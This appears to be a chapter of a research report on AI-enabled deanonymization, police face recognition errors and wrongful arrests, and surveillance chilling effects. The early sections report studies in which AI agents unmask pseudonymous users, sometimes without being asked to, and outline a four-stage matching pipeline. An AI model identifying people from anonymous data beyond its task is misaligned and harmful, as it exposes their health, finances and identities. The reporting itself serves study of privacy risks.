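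In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that people's tastes could also identify them. Netflix had published film ratings by about 500,000 subscribers, with the names removed, for a competition. The two researchers found that a handful of ratings with approximate dates usually matched only one subscriber, and they linked some subscribers to public profiles on the film site IMDb. They had to design a matching method for that data, and the method needed neat tables of films, scores and dates.

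AI agents can now identify people in anonymous data without a custom method. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues gave agents a pool of 1,000 Netflix users and a few altered ratings from one of them. With only two ratings, an agent running GPT-5 found the right user 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the 2008 method. Claude 4.5 scored 53.3%, slightly worse than the old method. With eight ratings, the agents and the old method all scored above 97%. The agents' advantage is therefore mostly convenience on neat data, but it is larger on messier data. From the search histories AOL released in 2006, the researchers chose 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access identified 10 of the people, and the researchers confirmed each one against public evidence. Anyone who links such a history to a name also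 learns anything that person searched for about illness, debt or divorce.

Ko and colleagues also found that agents linked records to people without being asked. Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 of 20 invented cases where the instructions described an ordinary analysis task.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of pseudonymous accounts. Its first test used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify the user. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. That is a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. At Bankston and Soltani's rate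 of $50 an hour, $4 pays for less than five minutes of an FBI agent's time.

For their larger tests the researchers divided the work into four stages:

1. *Extract*: a model condenses a person's posts into a short description, covering things like work, places and interests.
2. *Search*: software compares that description with those of thousands of candidates and keeps the most similar.
3. *Reason*: a model studies this shortlist and picks the best match, or none.
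4. *Calibrate*: the system scores its confidence in each match and reports only those above a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer names and fewer mistakes.

They tried this on 987 LinkedIn profiles, looking for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The table gives the recall of three methods at a given precision.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
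|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted version of the 2008 Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| With detailed reasoning added | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The rise from 0.1% to 45.1% is partly because the old method was designed for film ratings, not job histories. Lermen and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison on 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films, splitting each user's posts between two sets of forums and trying to rejoin them. At 99% precision, the new method matched 2.8% of users, while the old one matched none. Recall was much higher for people who wrote more, rising at 90% precision from 3.1% for users who had mentioned only one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

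The researchers warn that the Hacker News profiles they tested are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link an account to LinkedIn probably weren't trying to stay anonymous, and may have posted clues that a whistleblower would have left out. The researchers accept that their recall figures may be too high for ordinary users, but argue that a careful attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses on other accounts than on the test profiles.

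Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried to identify the people in 1,250 anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published about how people use AI at work. They could verify matches for 43, or 3.4%. This is a minimum, because nobody has a list of the true names to check the other interviews against. They also tested models on 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had advertised their identities on Reddit, and the best models named 47% to 48% of those people.

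Wen and Li also tested defences. They masked the names of places, organisations and the like in a sample of artificial interviews that at least one model had solved, and at least one model still solved 85.3% of them. Telling the models to respect privacy worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the agent had already found it during its search, so anyone who can read the search records may still be able to get the name.

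### Recognising an author from one text

Some models can now identify a writer from a passage of text without searching. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 had identified her from unpublished drafts, including text from her school days. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), passages of 150 words were enough, though the model could not identify people who had published nothing under their own names.

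Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested this on 15,136 anonymous reviews that researchers had written for a machine learning conference in 2020. The reviews had never been public, and only the team member who had helped run the conference handled them. Given a single review and no web access, Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 55% of the time. On new Reddit comments, it gave the right username 31% of the time. This would let someone link a new anonymous post to an account with years of history, although a username is not a legal name.

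Nobody had published the reviewers' names, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It had probably learned how these people write, and what they work on, from their other texts. It was right 69% of the time for Reddit users with more than 500 posts in a forum over the past year, and 2% of the time for users who had not been active there. The researchers also asked the model to rate how familiar it was with each conference reviewer. It then correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by people it rated most familiar, and none of those by people it rated unknown. Because re-identification overlaps with memorisation here, differential privacy that treated each person's writing as one record should weaken this ability, but it would not affect an agent that looks people up on the web.

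People who have written a lot in public are the most exposed, and they can do little about it now. Deleting old posts does not remove what existing models have learned from them. Having an AI rewrite each Reddit comment to disguise its style reduced the accuracy of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, from 16.8% to 10.4%. The Claude models refused fewer than 2% of requests. Most people have written far less, but an attacker can use a model's stated confidence to judge who is recognisable. On the public texts, 87% of Fable 5.2's answers were right when it stated a confidence of at least 25%.

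### When few accounts can be matched

Every account in the Hacker News test belonged to somebody the agent could in principle find. Outside a test, many accounts belong to people who have left no public trace to match, and the base rate then matters as much as it does in face recognition. Lermen and colleagues express this in a formula:

Precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)G)

Here π is the share of accounts that can be matched to anyone, T is recall, F is the share of matchable accounts that get a wrong name, and G is the share of unmatchable accounts that get a name anyway.

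In the Hacker News test, π was 1, T was 67% and F was 25 out of 338, or 7.4%. Suppose someone runs the same agent on 10,000 accounts, of which only 1,000 are identifiable, and it gives a wrong name to 7.4% of both the identifiable and the unidentifiable accounts. It would name about 670 accounts correctly and about 740 wrongly, 74 of them identifiable and 666 not. Precision would fall from 90% to about 48%, so more than half of the names would be wrong. If only 3.4% of the accounts were identifiable, as in the verified matches from the Anthropic interviews, precision would be about 24%.

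This result depends heavily on the assumed rate at which the agent wrongly names unmatchable accounts, which the Hacker News test did not measure. The true rate could be higher because there is no right answer to find, or lower because the agent may decline to answer when nothing fits well. If it wrongly named only 1% of these accounts, precision would be about 80%.

An attacker can also set a higher confidence threshold for accepting a name. Lermen and colleagues tested this on Reddit accounts that they had split in two by date, with 5,000 further accounts that had no match. They calculated that a strict threshold would still identify at least 9% of users who had a match, at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had one. But the system would then have to falsely name no more than about one in a million accounts without a match, and a test on 5,000 accounts cannot establish so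 low a rate. A system that made no mistakes on 5,000 accounts might still have an error rate of six in 10,000, which would put precision below 2%. The calculation is more convincing when more accounts have a match, such as one in ten.

Someone trying to identify one anonymous poster can check a suggested name by other means, such as asking an acquaintance, so wrong matches hinder them little. An agency that scans a whole forum and acts on the matches without checking them would harm many people who never wrote the posts.

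### Whether a guess violates privacy

Suppose a model reads the Melbourne woman's comments and correctly concludes that she has depression. On one view, this doesn't violate her privacy, because she published the comments herself and a perceptive reader might have reached the same conclusion. People draw inferences about one another all the time, and they could hardly respect a right that forbade them to.

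However, she never chose to reveal her depression, and could not have, because she had no way of knowing what her remarks about sleep and cancelled plans would reveal together. "Privacy Rights and Public Information" (2019), by the philosophers Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson, argued that people who publish one fact do not give up their privacy over other facts that can be inferred from it. Contextual integrity supports the same view if the conclusion moves from a forum to an employer. The appeal to everyday inference is persuasive when a reader has a passing thought, but much less so when a company asks the same question about every user of a forum and stores the answers.

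If the model is wrong and she is not depressed, she may still have a privacy complaint, as well as one about inaccuracy or damage to her reputation. Nobody has learned anything true about her, but the company searched her writing for signs of illness just as it would have if the guess had been right, and whether it wronged her should not depend on the result. A false guess can also lead her to give up private information, if the only way to correct it is to show an employer her medical records. When re-identification picks the wrong person, the account's owner stays hidden and a stranger has to explain where they were and what they write online.

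EU law gives extra protection to data revealing matters such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Organisations may process such data only under specific exceptions, for example with explicit consent. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers data from which somebody could infer such facts. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to declare their partners' names for publication online. The court held that publishing a partner's name was processing sensitive data, because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.

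In 2023 the court held that the ban applies even if the information revealed is wrong, and even if the company was not trying to obtain sensitive information. The case was a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority over data about people's visits to other websites and apps. In 2024 the court added that a customer's order for medicines from an online pharmacy is health data even if the medicines are only probably for that customer. The court's adviser in that case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had recommended the opposite because people also buy medicines for others.

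Critics object that the court's approach could make almost any data sensitive, because a surname can hint at religion and a shopping list at pregnancy. The approach depends on what data can reveal, so the category of sensitive data will grow as models get better at inference. In "A Right to Reasonable Inferences" (2019), the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed regulating high-risk inferences directly. Organisations would have to show that the data is a fair basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to the decision, and that the method is reliable. A company that labelled the Melbourne woman depressed would have to defend that label.

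## Mistaken identity: face recognition and wrongful arrest

When police face recognition software identifies the wrong person, that person can go to jail, whereas someone an AI agent wrongly links to an anonymous account may have to disown another person's posts. Police forces have used face recognition for much longer than they have used language models, so official tests and lawsuits have documented its mistakes in more detail.

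### How a face search works

Suppose a detective has a still from a shop's security camera and wants a name. A search usually takes five steps:

1. Software finds the face in the still, known as the *probe image*, then crops and straightens it.
2. A neural network converts the face into a template, often a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network on millions of labelled photographs, until pictures of one person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones.
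3. The software compares the probe's template with every template in a database, such as one of arrest photographs, and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It ranks the candidates by score. Some systems show only those above a threshold, while others always show a fixed number, such as 20.
5. A person looks through the candidates and decides whether any of them is the person in the still.

A system that always shows 20 candidates will do so even if the culprit is not in the database. All 20 are then innocent, and the top candidates are the people who look most like the culprit. A similarity threshold removes many of these lookalikes, but a strict one also removes true matches, especially when the still is dark, blurred or taken from above.

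A similarity score of 93% is easy to misread as a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. That chance also depends on how many other people in the database would score as high, and on whether the culprit is in it at all.

Human reviewers miss many face recognition errors. In 2015 the psychologist David White and colleagues tested people on candidate lists from software that screened passport applications. The participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate, but many police reviewers lack that training.

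### Why large databases produce false matches

Let f be the false match rate, the chance that a comparison between two different people produces a match. The chance that one comparison avoids a false match is 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all N comparisons in a search avoid one is (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^N

With f at one in a million, the results are:

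| Pictures in the database | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|
| 18,000 (about the size of a London police watchlist) | 2% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% |

CaraComp's *Facial recognition* (2026), a post on a software vendor's news page, describes a trial by London's police. In the trial, around 100 officers can photograph someone with a phone, without the person's consent, and compare the picture with about one million custody photographs.

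The 63% is not a forecast for that trial, because f depends on the software, the threshold and the quality of the pictures. The Metropolitan Police's live cameras have a much lower false match rate. If their watchlists in 2025 held about 17,000 people, as the one at King's Cross did in 2026, 12 false alerts in three million faces is roughly one false match in four billion comparisons. At that rate, a search of a million pictures would produce a false match about once in 4,000 searches. A detective with a blurred still may need a much looser threshold to get any candidates.

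The formula also leaves out differences in how easily people are confused with one another. A person faces a higher than average risk of a false match if the database contains their brother, or many people of the same race, sex and age. If f is ten times higher for one group, searching 100,000 pictures is as risky for its members as searching a million is for everyone else.

### Live cameras and the base rate

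Live cameras compare each face with a much smaller watchlist, but they scan a great many people who are not on it. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 20 of them are on the watchlist, and the software detects 90% of those 20. It will raise 18 true alerts. The number of false alerts depends on how often the software wrongly flags one of the other 99,980 people.

| False alerts per face scanned | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
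|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | 100 | 85% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| 1 in 250,000 (Metropolitan Police, 2025) | 18 | 0.4 | 2% |

The Metropolitan Police's own results are at least as good as those in the bottom row. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) counted 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. The force recorded 10 false alerts in that year. If each arrest followed a true alert, at most about 1% of the alerts were wrong. In April 2026, the force said that live cameras had led to more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, and that more than 1,400 people had been charged or cautioned. For 2025, South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports more than 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests, or about three arrests for every 10,000 faces.

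Results elsewhere depend on how many wanted people pass the cameras. Sussex Police scanned 180,000 faces and got 61 alerts, all correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The force's false alert rate per face scanned was about as low as the Metropolitan Police's, but 100% of its alerts were false because the cameras found nobody on the list.

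A false alert can be unpleasant even without an arrest. The London cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson, a community worker, in February 2024. He said that officers held him for more than 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints.

### Error rates by race, sex and age

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the best-known study of unequal error rates. It tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million pictures of 8 million people. When the algorithms compared one face with another, many of them produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Women had more false matches than men, and children and the elderly had more than other adults. But some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups.

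NIST's recent tests show very small differences between demographic groups for the most accurate face recognition algorithms, but most algorithms are still more likely to misidentify women, the elderly and people with darker skin, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026). Average results are therefore a poor guide to how the algorithm used by any one police force performs.

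Error rates depend on the match threshold as well as the algorithm. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's live software in 2023. At a threshold of 0.6, the software identified 89% of the people it should have, and false alerts did not differ by race or sex to a statistically significant degree. At lower thresholds, Black people set off more false alerts than others. The Metropolitan Police says it never goes below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64.

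In results the Home Office published in December 2025, the laboratory found much larger differences in the software that British forces used to search stored pictures in the Police National Database. When the person in the probe image was not in the database, the software still returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The Guardian reported that month that police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed this after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm that could run without significant bias.

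Eight of the 10 false alerts from live facial recognition cameras in the Metropolitan Police's annual figures involved Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The likelihood of such an imbalance arising by chance depends on the racial makeup of the people scanned. If 40% of them were Black, a system with equal error rates across races would produce eight or more false alerts involving Black people out of ten about 1% of the time. If half were Black, it would do so about 5% of the time. Black people make up less than a seventh of London's population, though their share is larger in some of the districts where the police put cameras. The makeup of the watchlist also matters. People tend to resemble others of their own race and sex, so a list with many Black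 people on it would expose Black passers-by to more false alerts even if the software were equally accurate across races.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

Most of the known wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the US began with a search of stored pictures. In April 2026 Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), listed 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested between February 2019 and August 2025 after a false match. Most of them are Black.

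Many of the mistakes should have been easy to spot. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, but the man in the picture did not. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Randal Reid spent nearly a week in jail over thefts in Louisiana, and a sheriff's office there later paid him $200,000, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

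Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, where she had never been. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the culprit to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with her name. The investigator's memo to police in one county, quoted in an ACLU letter to that force (ACLU, 2026), mentioned face recognition software but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her. Detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked alike. Yu and Wessler write that her social media posts, tagged with locations in Oklahoma, would have shown she was somewhere else.

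Nobody knows how many wrongful arrests face recognition has led to. US police forces have no general duty to report them, and defendants who never learn of the search cannot attribute their arrest to it. In an Ohio murder case, police left the face search out of their warrant application, and a trial judge threw out the evidence they found under the warrant, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. Had the search stayed secret, the case file would have recorded the discovery of the weapon with no sign that police had used face recognition. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how evidence that police find later, such as a vehicle or a confession, can hide the software's role in choosing the suspect.

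Wrongly accused people also have good reason to have their records erased. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man, identified as "Nick", whose arrest cost him $45,000 and led to a court-ordered separation from his daughter. A judge ordered officials to expunge the case. Nick does not appear to be on the ACLU's list, and Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested, is not on it either, so the public total is at least 16.

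Sixteen is a small number compared with how often police use the software. Clearview AI, one supplier, told the BBC in 2023 that US police had run nearly a million searches with its product alone. But 16 is a minimum, and nobody has counted how many of those searches led to an arrest, so these figures can't give a meaningful error rate.

### How a match contaminates a line-up

Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the arrests to line-ups in which police showed witnesses a person the software had picked. The case of Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers, Florida, shows how this can happen. Much of what follows comes from his side of an ongoing lawsuit.

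1. In November 2023 someone tried to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. Police had a picture of the suspect, but a poor one.
2. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the picture through a statewide face search system. The system returned Dillon with a similarity score of 93%, as Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports.
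3. Police put Dillon's photograph among pictures of similar-looking men and showed them to two witnesses, and both picked him.
4. An officer used the match and the line-up to apply for an arrest warrant. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the application left out evidence from plate-reading cameras.
5. In August 2024 police arrested Dillon at home. He says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

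Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that the police said they had not relied on face recognition alone, because two witnesses had identified Dillon. These identifications were weak confirmation because they were not independent of the match. The software had selected Dillon because he looked like the man in the picture, and the witnesses were also choosing the man who looked most like the person they remembered.

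Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a suspect is guilty before the line-up, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If police found the suspect through a car registration, an innocent one looks no more like the culprit than the other men in the line-up, and a witness might pick him 10% of the time. After a witness picks him, the chance that he is guilty is

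(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

If a face search found the suspect and he is innocent, he probably looks like the culprit, so a witness might pick him 50% of the time. Replacing 0.1 with 0.5 in the formula gives a 23% chance of guilt, barely more than before the line-up. If a second witness also picks him, the chance of guilt rises to only 26%, compared with 90% for a suspect found through the car registration. The two cases could look equally strong to a judge reading the warrant application.

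The ACLU (2024) similarly argued, in a brief in Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit, that a witness identification is inherently suggestive when it rests only on the result of a face search. Detroit police had arrested Woodruff for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

A federal judge has considered Osorio's claim that Ryan Kilmer, a police detective in Florence, Kentucky, relied solely on face recognition to identify him as the man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. Reports differ on the date of the arrest; ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, puts it in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

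On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. At this stage, he also rejected Kilmer's claim of qualified immunity, which protects US officials from being sued for damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He found "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

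At this stage of a lawsuit, the judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing, so the ruling does not establish what the detective did. It also does not bind other courts. In practice, the ruling matters mostly for its immunity finding, because officers who expect to be personally liable have a reason to check a match before acting on it.

According to the complaint, the Florence police already had a policy of treating matches only as leads. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy likewise requires officers to use other evidence to establish that the matched person is the culprit. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer who arrested Jason Killinger in Nevada testified in 2026 that such a match needed corroboration and that he had none.

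### The Detroit settlement

Since 2019, Detroit police have had a policy that a face recognition match can never be the only basis for an arrest. The policy did not protect Woodruff in February 2023, because the victim had also picked her photograph from a line-up, which formally counted as corroboration.

In 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had arrested in January 2020 after a false face recognition match in a shoplifting case. Under the settlement, officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. They also need evidence that doesn't depend on what the suspect looks like, such as a phone's location or a fingerprint. Indiana has a similar protection in state law.

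Detroit police ran 136 face recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update. All nine searches in 2025 concerned Black men, and only one produced a lead. The settlement partly explains the decline, but these figures alone cannot show how much of it, or whether the settlement prevented wrongful arrests. Only three such arrests had come to light in Detroit since 2019, so a year or two without one could be luck. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police oversight board, welcomed the decline and said the technology should be a last resort. Someone who thinks the technology solves serious crimes could see the decline as a loss.

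### Better software and corroboration rules

Supporters of face recognition argue that police can prevent wrongful arrests by using better algorithms, which will produce fewer false matches, and by requiring corroboration before acting on a match. Some evidence supports this. A few phone calls would probably have cleared Kimberlee Williams and Dillon, and London's police, who have an officer review each alert, report no arrests from false ones. Police also arrested the wrong people long before they had this software. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to about two thirds of the US convictions that DNA evidence later overturned, so a face search followed by an independent check could well be safer than a line-up alone.

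Better algorithms will help less if databases keep growing. If the false match rate per comparison falls tenfold while the database grows tenfold, the chance that a search returns a false match stays about the same. The remaining false matches will also be closer lookalikes, which are harder for officers and witnesses to reject. People tend to check a tool less carefully when it is usually right.

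Corroboration rules are more promising, but the cases in Florence and Reno show that an internal policy achieves little when an officer ignores it. Detroit's newer rule comes from a legal settlement and Indiana's from a statute, which should make them harder to ignore. Judges can also ask what other evidence there is before they issue a warrant, but they will know to ask only if police disclose the search. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) goes further and proposes special warrants for face recognition. The supporters are probably right that police could prevent most arrests of this kind if they disclosed their searches and obtained truly independent evidence.

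Reducing errors would not satisfy people who, like Statewatch, object to the identity check itself. Big Brother Watch raised the same objection to the scans at the London stations. Nor would it have helped Glukhin, whom the Moscow police identified correctly. Some police rules already treat this as a separate problem. Detroit's policy prohibits using face recognition for surveillance at protests, and Kentucky's model policy forbids identifying people who are exercising constitutional rights in public unless there is probable cause to believe that someone has committed an offence. An accurate system can identify a peaceful marcher as easily as a wanted man, so marchers would depend entirely on such rules for protection.

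## Self-censorship and the suppression of protest

People who have to rely on police rules for protection from surveillance may decide not to join a march. Surveillance can therefore reduce turnout at a protest without any arrests, and there is no record of the people who stayed away.

### What counts as a chilling effect

A *chilling effect* occurs when people refrain from lawful speech or action because they fear consequences, for instance from being watched. Suppose three people decide against joining a march after hearing that the police will use face recognition. Only the first has experienced a chilling effect. He had planned to walk peacefully, but thinks the police might put his name on a list. The second had planned to throw bottles at officers, so the cameras deterred him from a crime, as the police intended. The third worries that her colleagues would shun her if they knew her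 views, and would worry about this even without cameras.

People's motives for staying silent are hard to separate in practice. In a 2014 survey by the Pew Research Center, Americans were more willing to discuss government surveillance in person than on social media, and those who thought they held a minority opinion were less willing to discuss it anywhere. The reluctance of those who felt outnumbered looks like fear of disapproval, but the reluctance to use social media could come from that or from fear of surveillance. Vague laws also make it harder to distinguish a chilling effect from the deterrence of crime, because people who can't tell what is illegal will avoid some things that are lawful.

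US judges have often been sceptical of chilling effects. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the Army's collection of data on civilians, holding that feeling chilled was not enough without a specific present harm or a threat of one. In 2013 it dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance for similar reasons (Penney, *Chilling Effects*, 2016). Evidence of chilling effects is hard to collect because researchers have to estimate what people would have said if nobody had been watching. Frederick Schauer, who wrote an early classic account of the theory in 1978, thought its assumptions about human behaviour were most likely unprovable.

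Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, model the decision to speak mathematically. In the version where every offence carries the same punishment, a person whose wish to dissent exceeds what the authority tolerates speaks her mind if

b(d − t) > s[v + (1 − v)d]

d is how strongly she wants to dissent and t is how much dissent the authority tolerates, both on a scale from 0 to 1. b is her boldness, s is the severity of the punishment, and v is the level of surveillance, from 0 to 1. The left side is what she gains by speaking freely instead of stopping at the tolerated level. The right side is the punishment multiplied by the chance that the authority notices her, which is higher for stronger dissent.

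Suppose d is 0.8, t is 0.2, b is 2 and s is 1.3, so the left side is 1.2. If v is 0.5, the right side is 1.17, so she speaks. If better software raises v to 0.9, the right side becomes 1.27 and she censors herself, although the law and the penalty have not changed. If s is zero, she speaks however closely the authority watches. People do not calculate this exactly, but the formula explains why the same camera might have little effect in one country and a large effect in another.

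### Searches after the Snowden leaks

The first large studies of online chilling effects used the publicity about NSA surveillance in June 2013 as a natural experiment. Penney examined more than 81 million views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics and compared the trends before and after the leaks. Views fell by nearly 30%, and by more for the topics that survey respondents rated most sensitive, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016). The longer-term trend also changed, which Penney took as a sign of a lasting effect.

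The economist Catherine Tucker and the privacy advocate Alex Marthews studied Google searches for terms that nearly 6,000 people rated for sensitivity. In an early version of the study, reported by Vice, searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 2.2 percentage points. The final version, published in 2017, covered 41 countries and also found that searches for personally sensitive terms fell.

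Something else that changed in mid-2013 could explain part of either result, because the leaks were not a randomized experiment. Interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, and Penney had to treat separately the articles whose traffic jumped because of a war. The statistics blog StatsChat (2014) pointed out that Google searches in other categories had fallen by a similar amount, which makes fear of the government a less certain explanation.

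People's own reports of self-censorship are also unclear. Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* mentions a 2007 survey in which most Muslim Americans believed that the government was watching them but reported no change in what they did online. In a 2020 Swiss survey, by contrast, 20% to 45% of internet users said they held back, depending on the activity.

### An experiment in Switzerland

Two studies published in 2026 avoid the problem of outside events by assigning reminders of surveillance at random. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues tested the effect of reading about *dataveillance*, the automatic, continuous collection and analysis of people's digital traces. They recruited a representative sample of German-speaking Swiss internet users and analysed the 827 who answered at least 12 of 19 prompts over six weeks in autumn 2023.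 The researchers told participants the study was about reading news online.

Each prompt showed a short notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. For each participant and prompt, there was a 70% chance that both mentioned dataveillance and a 30% chance that neither did. On abortion, for instance, the article that didn't mention dataveillance covered new bans in US states, while the one that did described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared someone could use the data against them. Participants then answered questions about the topic. The researchers dropped two of the 19 topics because the articles about dataveillance had not made people feel more watched.

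The main analysis compared each person's answers after the two kinds of article.

| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Effect of reading about dataveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an opinion | comfort on a five-point scale | 0.17 points lower |
| Searching for information | said they were comfortable searching and pasted in a link | odds multiplied by 0.87 |
| Disclosing a personal fact | answered yes or no instead of saying they were not comfortable answering | odds multiplied by 0.77 |

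Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 80% of people would normally be comfortable searching, the odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.87 gives 3.48 to 1, or about 78%. For disclosure, the same 80% would fall to about 75%.

All three effects are small, though unlikely to be due to chance. Men and women differed by 0.36 points in their comfort with sharing opinions, about twice the effect of the articles. The researchers estimate that the effect on opinion sharing varied from person to person, from a fall of about 0.50 points to a rise of 0.17, and they suggest that some people respond to a threat to their freedom by asserting it.

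The researchers also compared people who happened to receive more articles about dataveillance over the six weeks with people who received fewer. Those who received more were less comfortable searching on average, but the differences for sharing opinions and disclosing facts were not statistically significant. The lack of significant differences is weak evidence against a lasting effect, because most participants received a similar mix of articles. For opinions, the estimated difference between seeing only dataveillance articles and seeing none was 0.42 points, larger than the effect within individuals but too uncertain to rule out zero.

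The articles raised people's general sense of being watched by only about 0.04 points on another five-point scale, while comfort with sharing opinions fell by four times as much. The articles may therefore have reduced comfort partly by making a particular risk vivid, or by describing other people who had withdrawn. A woman who reads that others are deleting their apps may delete hers without feeling any more watched than before.

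In follow-up discussions with 33 participants, some said they held back less in the study than in everyday life because they trusted the university. The experiment may therefore underestimate the effect in everyday life. Festic and colleagues also acknowledge that some caution is sensible. A person who refuses to give medical details to an unfamiliar website has protected herself, and counting her refusal as a lost freedom would exaggerate the harm.

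### An experiment in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's government has given people stronger reasons to be afraid. In 2019 it required them to install a certificate that could decrypt their internet traffic, but used the system for only about three weeks. In January 2022 hundreds of people died during mass protests and the government's response to them. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan online in November 2023.

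Before the political questions, one group read a reminder that the government might access information about online activity. A second group read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a third read only the usual instructions. All three groups could choose "prefer not to answer" when asked whether joining protests for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine were justified. A fourth question, about working more than 50 hours a week, tested whether the reminder made people less willing to answer questions in general.

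The reminder raised the refusal rate on the three political questions by an average of 3.3 percentage points, from about 31%. It had no measurable effect on the question about work. The increase came mainly from the protest question, the most sensitive of the three. The effect on the invasion question was only marginally significant, and the effect on the sanctions question was not statistically significant.

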